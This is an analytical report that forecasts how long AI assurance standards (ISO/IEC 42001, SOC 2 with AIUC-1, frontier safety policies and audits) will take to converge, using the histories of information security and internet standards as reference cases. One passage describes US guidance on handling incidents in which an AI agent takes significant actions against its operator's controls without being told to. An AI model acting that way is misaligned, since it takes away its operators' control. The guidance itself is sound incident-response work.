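# How long AI assurance standards will take to converge: a forecast from the history of security and internet standards

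## AI assurance and its standards at the end of 2026

AI assurance is the work of measuring, checking and reporting whether an AI system, or the organisation that develops or uses it, meets stated requirements. Companies can check their own systems or pay outsiders to do it. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), DSIT, the British technology ministry, counted over 524 companies active in the UK market and estimated the market's gross value added at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market. The ministry thought the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down.

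An assurance standard is a published document that sets out what an assessor must check, how to check it, or who may do the checking, so that different assessors can apply the same test. Accounting, product safety and information security have had such standards for decades, but those for AI are recent. Several exist, written by bodies that include an international standards organisation, a US government agency, and an insurer working with the accountancy profession. None is generally accepted as the basis for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Convergence would mean that assessors, companies and governments agree on common standards, use them widely and get consistent results from them. How long that takes will depend as much on committees, markets and laws as on AI.

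### From standard to accreditation

In September 2026 Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), which sells software for customer loyalty schemes, announced that it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages its AI, including a line of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). That announcement involves a standard, an assessment, a certificate and an accreditation, which press releases tend to conflate.

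The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, jointly publish the standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, assigned duties, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. Among other things, the organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. ISO does not inspect organisations against the standard.

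The assessment was an audit in which auditors from BSI, the British Standards Institution, examined the company's management system against the standard. An auditor turns each requirement into questions with checkable answers. For the impact assessment, an auditor might ask when the company last did one, who approved it, and what changed afterwards. Two auditors using the standard have to ask about the same things, but they can still disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

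An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually covers less than a customer would guess. Auditdata, a Danish company, holds one for its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. The certificate states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". A buyer therefore learns that Auditdata manages its AI as the standard prescribes, but not whether any given product is accurate or safe.

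Accreditation is independent recognition that a certifier has the competence, impartiality and processes to do its work, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a page by the certification company Bureau Veritas. Two national bodies, the Dutch Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), have accredited BSI for this standard. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reports that BSI was the first certifier UKAS accredited for it, in November 2025.

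Companies could hold certificates for AI management systems before any AI-specific rules existed on how auditors should award them. ISO and IEC published the standard for these systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 for four AI services, including its Bedrock platform. ISO and IEC did not publish rules for the certifiers until 2025. iTeh's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, presents those rules as a way to make audits of AI management systems consistent and reliable.

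### Forecasting from a reference class

People usually forecast how long a project will take by adding up the tasks they can see. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that such forecasts tend to be too optimistic, and that forecasters do better to start from how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg later turned this into a procedure for transport budgets, called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases (the reference class), finds how often or how fast the outcome occurred in it (the base rate), and then adjusts for whatever is special about the present case. If, to use invented figures, four out of ten earlier certification schemes merged with a rival within six years, the forecast for AI schemes starts at 40 per cent for six years. Anyone who wants a higher number has to name a difference and show that it sped up agreement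 in the past. The method suits AI assurance because the AI schemes are too young to have a record, while information security and the internet went through comparable stages whose dates are known. Its main weakness is the choice of class, because the best-known standards are those that succeeded, and a class made up only of those would give times that are too short.

AI assurance consists of two fields, which need separate forecasts because either could converge without the other. Organisational assurance covers how a company manages AI, whether it builds models or only buys them, and could apply to hundreds of thousands of organisations. Frontier model auditing is outside assessment of the safety and security of the most capable models and of the companies that build them. There are perhaps a dozen or two such companies. Certification firms dominate organisational assurance, while government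 institutes and specialist non-profits do much of the work in frontier model auditing.

### Organisational assurance

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main AI assurance standard. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* describes it as the first global standard on AI management systems, and according to the certifier DQS, it is open to any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. Certification involves follow-up audits, known as surveillance audits. AWS passed its first in November 2025, a year after announcing its certification.

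The usual source for the number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is the ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates from accredited certifiers. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reports that the latest edition covers ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, with figures as of 31 December 2025. The survey therefore has no earlier year from which to calculate growth. It counted more than 3.28 million certificates across all its standards, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001 (quality management), 739,390 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 599,532 for ISO 45001 (health and safety at work). The remaining total of roughly 330,000 is an upper limit for ISO/IEC 42001, because it also includes certificates for other standards, such as the much older information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001.

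The standard is meant for organisations that use AI. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the Estonian standards body, puts the share of EU enterprises that used AI in 2025 at 20 per cent. Eurostat's surveys of business technology cover about 1.5 million EU firms with ten or more staff, so a fifth is around 300,000 firms. Certifying half of them would take 150,000 certificates, close to half of the worldwide remainder, for Europe alone and for a standard that was two years old. The true number is very unlikely to be anywhere near that. DQS says only that the number of certified organisations is still growing.

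The second text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. This voluntary guide divides AI risk management into four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the context and what could go wrong), measure, and manage. Much of it overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, and published crosswalks match passages of one to clauses of the other. But NIST issues no certificate for the framework and accredits no assessors, so a company can truthfully say it follows the framework without any outside check. In a forecast of convergence, the framework is therefore more a common vocabulary than a rival scheme. A crosswalk is a much smaller step toward convergence than the owner of one document accepting audits under the other.

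Neither text contains a test that a model could fail. The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI is meant to fill that gap. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks and helps write the series, describes a division of labour in which ISO standards set broad objectives by consensus and benchmark bodies turn them into numbers that a developer can measure. It argues that a language model can give two different answers to the same input, so a developer has to keep measuring how often the answers are acceptable. A civil engineer, by comparison, can sign off a bridge once, because the bridge does not change with each car that crosses it. MLCommons has its own benchmarks to promote, but the point about varying outputs is sound. MLCommons also cites the safety ratings for new cars, a precedent that suggests progress may be slow, since five-star vehicles took several decades to rise from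 a negligible share to more than 86 per cent of one large market.

The newest development is a joint certification that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in October 2026. They present it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for accounting firms, describes it as a combination of the two existing schemes, aimed at AI agents. SOC 2, whose criteria the AICPA owns, is a report in which a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems, and American software buyers routinely ask for one. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from AIUC, which also insures them.

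Firms moved quickly to take part. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited assessor for AIUC-1. Two weeks later the software company BlackLine said that its product was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Being first in so narrow a category is mostly a marketing claim, but it shows what kind of company is buying certification. AIUC-1 is attractive because a company that already pays for a SOC 2 report can add AI to it without starting a new relationship with a certifier of ISO standards. However, within ten days of the launch the AICPA opened a public consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

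The pairing joins two complementary schemes but does not settle the main rivalry. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, whereas BlackLine's covers a platform. A company could have excellent procedures and an unreliable agent, or the reverse, and a customer comparing two suppliers that both advertise an AI certificate may be comparing different things. Europe is also adding EN 18286, a quality-management standard written for the EU's AI Act.

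### Frontier model auditing

This field began in the autumn of 2023. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, had proposed the frontier safety policy, a company's public protocol for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. The first company piloted one that September. The UK government asked companies to publish such policies before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November, and released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) alongside the request. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing these policies, and four more joined later.

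By December 2025 twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them and identifies nine recurring elements. All twelve policies contain deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Fewer policies include the more demanding commitments. Nine set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger new precautions), nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a test can miss dangerous ones. METR counts six companies whose policies contain all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

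Even where two policies share an element, its content can differ enough to change the result of an audit, as with the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and to deploy them. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's concerns the additional expected harm, at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. One model could cross one of these thresholds but not another. An auditor who confirmed that each company had kept to its own policy could not rank the companies from those findings.

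*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal for what a proper audit would look like. Its more than forty authors include staff of METR, the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions, so the two fields share some people, although the authors did not necessarily agree with every claim. Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. They would use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to report how much confidence their work supports.

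At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice at the time of writing, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the baseline for all frontier developers. They wanted the most advanced developers to soon reach AAL-2, which calls for more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider view of its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and called for pilots to change that.

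The levels describe how deep an audit goes, not what a company must do to pass, so two auditors could both work at AAL-2 while holding companies to different criteria. Brundage and colleagues list high-quality standards among the most urgent challenges. They also want a programme to accredit frontier auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises those who audit listed American companies. The field has assessments but still lacks the standard and the accreditation. They estimate that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, which makes the annual follow-up visits used in ISO certification seem slow.

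Outside evaluators' access is improving. They have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Chief executives of frontier companies have now committed to embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access like that of an employee to systems, staff and documents. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also examines seven open design questions, including scope, duration, terms of engagement and what evaluators may disclose. An assurance standard would settle these questions, but for now each company and evaluator can settle them by contract.

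Governments have started on the measurement side. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, among them the United States, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice guidance, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member, described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for third-party evaluators and takes them through an evaluation in four parts:

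- defining the objective and choosing benchmarks to suit it;
- making results comparable, through the settings used to generate a model's outputs and the criteria used to score them;
- drawing out the model's full capability by repeated attempts;
- running the evaluation, keeping logs and finding bugs.

It builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on the same subject, so two governments' texts are already compatible. If evaluators adopt it, two teams testing the same model should disagree less often. But it covers only model testing, so it gives auditors no criteria for judging a company's security or decision-making. The network plans to address AI agents next.

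In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post of 12 October, AISI argued that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. It proposes to work out new technical practices with developers. These could later inform formal technical standards, and AISI does not seek to make them mandatory. A formal standard would therefore come last, after the practices have been developed, agreed to be the best ones, and taken to a standards body. This process has only begun. The programme has political support, since the prime minister committed the UK in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

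In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting, for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions against its operator's controls without being instructed to. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had issued early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

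These documents mostly cover different ground and rarely contradict one another, so a later standard could draw on all of them. There is more disagreement about what the dangers are. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which surveys American state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans, notes little agreement on the key risks and how they might arise. It adds that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

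### Four milestones

Convergence can pass four milestones. A first text exists once someone has published a document that an outsider can use to check a company. Rival schemes reach a shared text when they merge or their owners formally accept one another's results. Majority use means that more than half of the organisations a standard is meant for have been assessed against it. Results are consistent when independent assessors usually reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

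Organisational assurance passed the first milestone in December 2023. Whether frontier model auditing has passed it is less clear. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a first text. One of its measures, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. An outsider can check that the tiers exist, but each company chooses where to set them, so two signatories could comply while accepting quite different levels of risk. The table uses a strict reading, under which this is not enough to count as a first text.

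| | Organisational assurance | Frontier model auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework both deal with managing AI risk; SOC 2 and AIUC-1 now form a joint offering | All twelve company policies include deployment safeguards and accountability; the network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2 |
| Conflict | ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system, AIUC-1 an AI product | Capability thresholds and conditions for halting differ between companies |
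| First text | Reached, December 2023 | Not reached; the EU code comes closest |
| Shared text | Not reached; the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 pairing is a partial step | Not reached |
| Majority use | Not reached | Not reached |
| Consistent results | Not shown; rules for certifiers date only from 2025 | Not reached; first guidance on comparable tests in July 2026 |

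## Defining convergence and choosing comparable cases

Forecasting when AI assurance standards will converge requires choosing a starting date and an end point. The history of ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, shows how much the answer depends on both. ISO and IEC published it in October 2005. *Introducing ISO/IEC 27001:2013 and ISO/IEC 27002:2013* (Nash, 2013) traces the need for it to the British trade ministry in the late 1980s, more than fifteen years earlier. Publication came just under eleven years after the first British Standard on the subject, in February 1995, and six years after BSI added a version that auditors could certify companies against, which Nash dates to 1999. If convergence instead means that most organisations hold a certificate, it has still not happened after more than thirty years.

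### A test for each milestone

The four milestones are useful for forecasting only if someone with no stake in the answer could tell from public documents whether a field has reached them.

For the first text, the stranger gives the document and a company's records to a competent outsider who did not help write it, and asks for a verdict on each requirement. The milestone is reached if "not met" is a possible verdict. A list of suggestions fails this test because a company can ignore a suggestion without breaking a rule. ISO/IEC 42001 passes, but the NIST framework does not.

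A shared text counts as convergence if a company assessed under one scheme can give the result to a customer who asked for the other and have it accepted without a second audit. The owners of the schemes must state this in writing, since individual customers differ in what they accept. A crosswalk between two documents does not count, because the company still needs both audits.

A standard reaches majority use when more than half of the organisations within the scope it defines hold a valid assessment by an outsider. Self-declarations do not count. The forecaster has to settle how many organisations are in scope before counting certificates, and the number needed for a majority differs greatly between the two AI fields. Organisational assurance would need about 150,000 certificates among EU firms alone, while frontier model auditing would need seven audits if the field consists of the twelve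 companies that had published safety policies by the end of 2025.

Testing for consistent results requires an experiment in which two assessors work separately from the same file. The milestone counts as reached if they give the same overall verdict in at least four cases out of five. That threshold is a convention, and a forecaster could defend a somewhat higher or lower one. The choice of companies matters more. If two assessors each passed nine companies in ten at random, both would pass 81 per cent of the companies and both would fail 1 per cent, so they would agree 82 per cent of the time, enough to meet the threshold. The sample therefore has to include a good number of companies that ought to fail.

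The UK government asked for a similar property in 2023, suggesting that companies define their risk thresholds through specific observations so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one. It also acknowledged that the science of evaluation was probably too young to provide observations that would reliably catch every identified risk.

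A field can reach the milestones in any order. In frontier model auditing, government institutes have begun work on comparable test results before anyone has published a first text.

### The starting date

Time to convergence is counted from the first public document that sets out, for more than one organisation, the practices that outsiders are to check. Anyone can look up when such a document was published, and failed efforts produce these documents too. A committee's first meeting is a worse starting point because its date is hard to find, and historians tend to record it only for standards that succeeded. The final standard's publication date is easy to find, but starting there would leave out the years of argument that the forecast is supposed to measure.

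For organisational assurance, the rule gives a start date of December 2023, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's framework came out eleven months earlier, but it doesn't provide for an outside check. Counting from NIST's framework instead would add eleven months to the elapsed time.

For frontier model auditing, the rule sets the start date at 27 October 2023, when the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The document qualifies because its practices include external verification and independent audits. One company had adopted a safety policy the month before, but that policy bound only the company itself. The government's document described nine processes. The first was responsible capability scaling, which means setting risk thresholds in advance and tying precautions to them. Six came from commitments that leading companies had made in July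 2023, such as testing models, sharing information and securing model weights. The government added two more, on monitoring misuse and auditing training data. The document does not count as a first text because it mandated none of these practices and described them as a menu, so no company could fail it.

By December 2026 both clocks stand at about three years.

### Information security, 1995 to 2025

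The history of ISO/IEC 27001 is long enough to time against all four tests. According to the book *The Case for ISO 27001*, a working party of the British trade ministry and leading companies began work in 1992. It produced BS 7799, a code of practice for managing information security, which BSI's catalogue entry, *Information security management* (1995), dates to 15 February 1995. BSI had issued an earlier version as guidance in 1993, so a strict reading of the starting rule could add about a year and a half to every duration below.

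The British offered the standard to ISO in the summer of 1996 and narrowly lost the vote. Several countries that had voted in favour adopted it anyway. Australia and New Zealand replaced the references to British law and published the text as their own standard. The Netherlands adopted it in full and had a certification scheme running by early 1997, before the British scheme, c:cure, began in April 1997.

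BS 7799 was a code of practice, and it allowed organisations to add safeguards that it did not list, so assessors had no clear basis for passing or failing anyone. BSI solved this with a second part, BS 7799-2, which specified what an organisation must do and what an assessor must check. Sources disagree on the date of this step. Humphries (2024), who led the ISO group responsible for the standard, gives 1997 in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, while Nash gives 1999 and others give 1998.

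The second attempt at ISO went faster. BSI's committee proposed a revised first part through ISO's fast-track procedure in October 1999, the ballot closed in August 2000, and ISO and IEC published the text as ISO/IEC 17799 on 1 December after eight minor changes. BSI issued the UK edition, *Information technology. Code of practice for information security management* (2001), six years to the day after the original. c:cure had lost ground to certification under a set of European guidelines for accrediting certifiers, and the trade ministry withdrew its support in October 2000. ISO/IEC 17799 was still a code of practice, so auditors kept certifying companies against the British second part until ISO/IEC 27001 replaced it in 2005.

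Use of the standard grew much more slowly than agreement on its text. ISO (2008) counted 5,797 certificates at the end of 2006, the first year for which it had figures, and 7,732 a year later. Japan held 4,896 of the 2007 certificates, about 63 per cent, and the United Kingdom held 519. ISO (2017) reported 33,290 certificates for 2016. The count was down to 31,910 in 2018 but rose to 44,499 in 2020, according to the Chartered Quality Institute's *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications*. The dip may reflect missing reports, since ISO had warned that some certifiers send it no data. By the end of 2024 there were 96,709 certificates, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025).

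From 2006 to 2024 the number of certificates grew by about 17 per cent a year, doubling roughly every four and a half years. That is fast for a business standard, but this one is open to organisations of every kind and is still far from majority use. Global ACI's latest total leaves at most about 330,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and the smaller standards combined. Even if each were an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate held by a different EU firm, they would cover only 22 per cent of the EU's 1.5 million firms with ten or more staff. At 17 per cent a year, the number of certificates worldwide would reach half the number of those EU firms in the late 2030s, more than forty years after BS 7799.

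Other published totals can make the standard look more widespread. *Forecasting the diffusion of ISO/IEC 27001* gives 85,000 certificates for 2020, but ISO counted only 44,486 that year. The higher figure is close to ISO's count of 84,166 certified sites. A site is a permanent location where an organisation works, and one certificate can cover dozens. Humphries reports that over 500,000 organisations have been issued certificates, but that figure covers 25 years, while the ISO Survey counts the certificates valid on a single day. A forecaster who mixed these measures could be wrong by a factor of five.

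The table gives the time to each milestone from February 1995, on a lenient and a strict reading of the tests.

| Milestone | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 0 years: BS 7799 itself | 2 to 4 years: BS 7799-2, which allows a fail |
| Shared text | 5.6 years: c:cure gives way to certification under the European guidelines, October 2000 | 10.7 years: ISO/IEC 27001, October 2005 |
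| Majority use | Not reached after 30.9 years | Not reached after 30.9 years |
| Consistent results | About 4 years: accredited certification begins, 1999 | Not shown |

If SOC 2 counts as a rival scheme to ISO/IEC 27001, information security still has no shared text after more than three decades. A supplier cannot simply give an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to a buyer who has asked for a SOC 2 report. The lenient date for consistent results is also generous. Accreditation shows that someone has checked the certifiers, but a count of certificates does not show whether two certifiers would have judged the same company alike.

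In early 1998, three years after BS 7799, an international ballot on an information security standard had failed, the Dutch and British had separate schemes, and a text with requirements that an organisation could fail to meet was only just arriving. Organisational AI assurance at the same age has an international standard, accredited certifiers and rules for accrediting them. Part of that lead comes from ISO/IEC 42001 copying the management-system form that information security had to work out. The lead is weak evidence about the later milestones, because the slow growth in ISO/IEC 27001 certificates came after the text had been settled. Frontier model auditing still lacks a first text after three years, which puts it closer to information security in 1997.

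### Choosing the cases

A reference class needs several histories, because each gives only one set of times. Others have already looked for histories that resemble AI's. Two Washington think tanks, CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology) and CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), held five sessions between July and October 2022 for people from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The organisers picked banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices as examples.

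International rules let the largest banks choose the size of their financial buffer within a set range, and a speaker noted that banks usually choose the riskier, more profitable end. Frontier developers that set their own risk thresholds have a similar choice. American regulators can clear a new medical device because it closely resembles an older one. After many small changes, each harmless alone, a device can differ greatly from the one that was tested. AI models also change gradually, and Narayanan and colleagues recommend that agencies decide in advance which changes call for a new test.

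The clearest timings came from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes its rules in seven stages, a process that speakers said can take 10 to 12 years. A government study found that rules issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. Cybersecurity standards took decades to mature. NIST needed four years to update its 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, a pace Narayanan and colleagues considered too slow for AI. The example from construction was LEED, a certificate for sustainable buildings. The private non-profit that owns LEED can revise it without going through a regulator, and property developers adopted it partly because efficient buildings save money.

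The workshops led to six conclusions:

- AI risk assessments should consider how systems depend on one another.
- The amount of testing should match the risk, and testers should return when a system changes.
- Small firms need help with compliance.
- Independent organisations can do much of the work, provided that accreditation keeps companies from seeking out the most lenient certifier.
- Voluntary standards and public criticism can work without regulation.
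- Standards bodies should coordinate, and check regularly whether their standards achieve anything.

On timing, Narayanan and colleagues say only that comprehensive AI standards may take several years.

*Learning From Other Models*, by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, instead considers financial auditing, food and drug regulation, and reporting on human rights and environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. ESG reporting is a warning for the fourth milestone because companies publish many assessments that follow different standards, so the results may be hard to compare.

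Two groups of experts thus chose rather different analogies, and neither was trying to forecast a date. A forecast needs a stated procedure, or its author can simply choose the cases that give the expected answer. Four features seem most likely to affect how long convergence takes:

- Who pays. If the assessed company pays, the standard spreads only as fast as customers or governments give it a reason to.
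- Whether users gain from sameness. Two phones that follow different network standards cannot connect, whereas two firms with different security certificates can still trade.
- What assessors measure. They can agree on the height of a handrail much sooner than on the quality of a company's management.
- How fast the object changes. A standard for something that changes monthly may be out of date before most organisations have adopted it.

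The forecaster uses judgement to score each candidate on each feature, from 0 (unlike the AI field) to 2 (much like it), before looking up how long the candidate took to converge. In the table below, the first number in each cell compares the candidate with organisational assurance and the second with frontier model auditing.

| Candidate | Who pays | Gain from sameness | What assessors measure | Pace of change | Total out of 8 |
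|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security certification | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 7 / 5 |
| Bank supervision | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Medical devices | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Sustainable buildings | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 3 |
| Workplace safety | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 |
| Internet protocols | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

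Information security is the best match for organisational assurance, and changing any one score by a point would not alter that. In both fields the audited company pays a certifier to examine how it is run. No candidate is a good match for frontier model auditing. Governments and non-profits do much of that auditing, assessors have to judge a model's behaviour as well as a company's management, and the model may change within weeks. Information security leads by only one point, so one different judgement would produce a tie. A forecast for frontier auditing based on information security should therefore have a wider margin of error.

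### Abandoned and unfinished standards

CSET and CNAS deliberately studied fields with well-established standards. That makes sense for learning how good standards come about, but it creates survivorship bias when estimating how long convergence takes, because it leaves out the cases that didn't last.

A list drawn from the encryption standards in use today would miss the Clipper Chip. In 1994 the US government issued a standard for a chip that would encrypt communications while letting law enforcement obtain the key. Mueller and Yoo (2025) recount in *Taking Standards Seriously* that the researcher Matt Blaze reported serious flaws in it the same year, that few people adopted it, and that the government dropped it a few years later.

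Suppose ten fields try to agree on a common text. Four succeed, after 3, 5, 6 and 8 years, and six give up. A forecaster who knows only about the four successes would expect a new field to need about five and a half years, and would miss that, judging by all ten, it has a 40 per cent chance of ever agreeing on a text.

Whether a case is a failure depends on whether the forecaster counts schemes or fields. The c:cure scheme closed after three and a half years, yet the information security field later agreed on an international text. Counting c:cure as a failure would make the field look less successful than it was, and leaving it out would hide the years the field spent on a scheme it later dropped. The field is the better unit because the question about AI is when each field will converge. All of a field's schemes then belong to one history, which begins with the first public document. The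 Clipper Chip still counts as a failure because no successor took over its purpose.

Unfinished cases need different treatment. Information security has not reached majority use, so we know only that it will take more than 30.9 years in total to get there. Suppose three fields have finished after 3, 5 and 9 years, and two are unfinished after 4 and 12. Leaving out the unfinished fields gives an average of 5.7 years, and treating their present ages as final gives 6.6. The true average must be higher than 6.6, because both unfinished fields will take longer than they have so far. A survival curve avoids both errors by including each unfinished field for as long as it has been observed, without assuming when it will finish.

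An abandoned field has to stay in the total as a case that will never converge. Recording it as unfinished would imply that it is as likely to converge as a field where people are still working.

### Interoperability standards as a guide to safety standards

Internet protocols score lowest in the table and are the best-known standards of all. Mueller and Yoo rely on them heavily. Mueller is a research fellow and Yoo a professor of law at the University of Pennsylvania, and their article argues that private, voluntary standards are the best realistic way to govern AI. They compare such standards with government regulation on four counts:

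- Competing standards can develop side by side, and the market can choose between them, as it chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for home networks.
- The people who write private standards know the technology better than officials do.
- Private bodies can react faster. EU lawmakers had to rework their draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.
- A voluntary standard can cross borders without a treaty.

They concede that large companies can dominate the process, that wide participation slows it down, and that nobody has to adopt the result.

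Mueller and Yoo's own article contains the strongest objection to applying this history to AI. Companies adopt a network protocol because their products will not connect without it. Some AI standards bring a similar benefit, but others only add costs. Their example is a standard for reducing algorithmic bias, which may not increase a company's profits in the short term. They also accept that AI systems, unlike the internet, work perfectly well when every country has different rules. If so, the speed at which internet protocols spread is weak evidence of how fast safety standards will spread.

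Mueller and Yoo offer several replies. Companies may adopt demanding standards to avoid stricter regulation. Courts can treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care. A company that chose a weak standard over one with broad public support would risk its reputation. These are reasons to adopt a respectable standard, but they would apply equally if there were five. Their best argument for convergence is that a developer selling in many countries saves money if it can build one system to one accepted framework, so it benefits from a common standard even though its product can work without one.

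Information security gives a rough measure of how strong that incentive is. International suppliers have long had the same reason to prefer one certificate, yet after three decades ISO/IEC 27001 has spread widely without reaching most organisations or displacing SOC 2. The incentive is real but weaker than the need for systems to connect, so internet protocols set the fast end of the forecast range for majority use. The objection matters less for the first two milestones, which require experts to agree on a document, whatever its subject.

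The same article also gives reasons to expect a slow start. Mueller and Yoo value a period of competition between standards because it shows which ones work, and during that period a field has no shared text. They also warn against writing standards before anyone knows what works. In the 1980s ISO designed a full set of network standards in advance, called OSI, with the support of many governments. Engineers found it too complex, and it lost to the internet's protocols, which their designers had first tested in working networks. A field that adopts the wrong text early and has to replace it may therefore take longer to converge than one that waited.

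## How long information security assurance schemes took

Computer security also has a text that governments adopted early and later replaced. The US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers in 1983, and a version written with Canada and four European countries replaced them in the late 1990s. Accountants' audits of service companies and government testing of encryption products also have long records. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the time for each scheme starts with the first public document that set out what outsiders should check, and unfinished cases are counted up to December 2026.

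### Evaluation of secure products

When computers began to serve several users at once in the 1960s, military customers had to keep people with low clearances away from secret files on the same machine. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a participant's account of what followed. The Defense Department first paid contractors to build secure systems, then in the late 1970s switched to writing criteria that commercial manufacturers could meet. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a government-funded research organisation, laid out the initial plans in October 1979. The department released a public draft in May 1982 and the final text, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in August 1983. People called it the Orange Book after its cover. The department reissued it as a formal standard in December 1985.

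The first text took 1.3 years, counting from the 1982 draft. The count could reasonably start earlier, since *Common Criteria Security Evaluation* traces the work back to a January 1973 Defense Department manual that defined the purpose of security testing. Starting there would add more than nine years to every duration below.

The Orange Book sorted systems into classes D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1, from lowest to highest. The most important boundary was between C2 and B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. A B1 system attaches a label such as "Secret" to each file and stops any program from copying its contents to a place where someone with a lower clearance could read them, even if the owner would allow it. Officials expected manufacturers to pass at C2, add labels soon afterwards and then move up to the higher classes. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating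 systems had passed at B2 or above, and it was clear that commercial customers would not use the labels.

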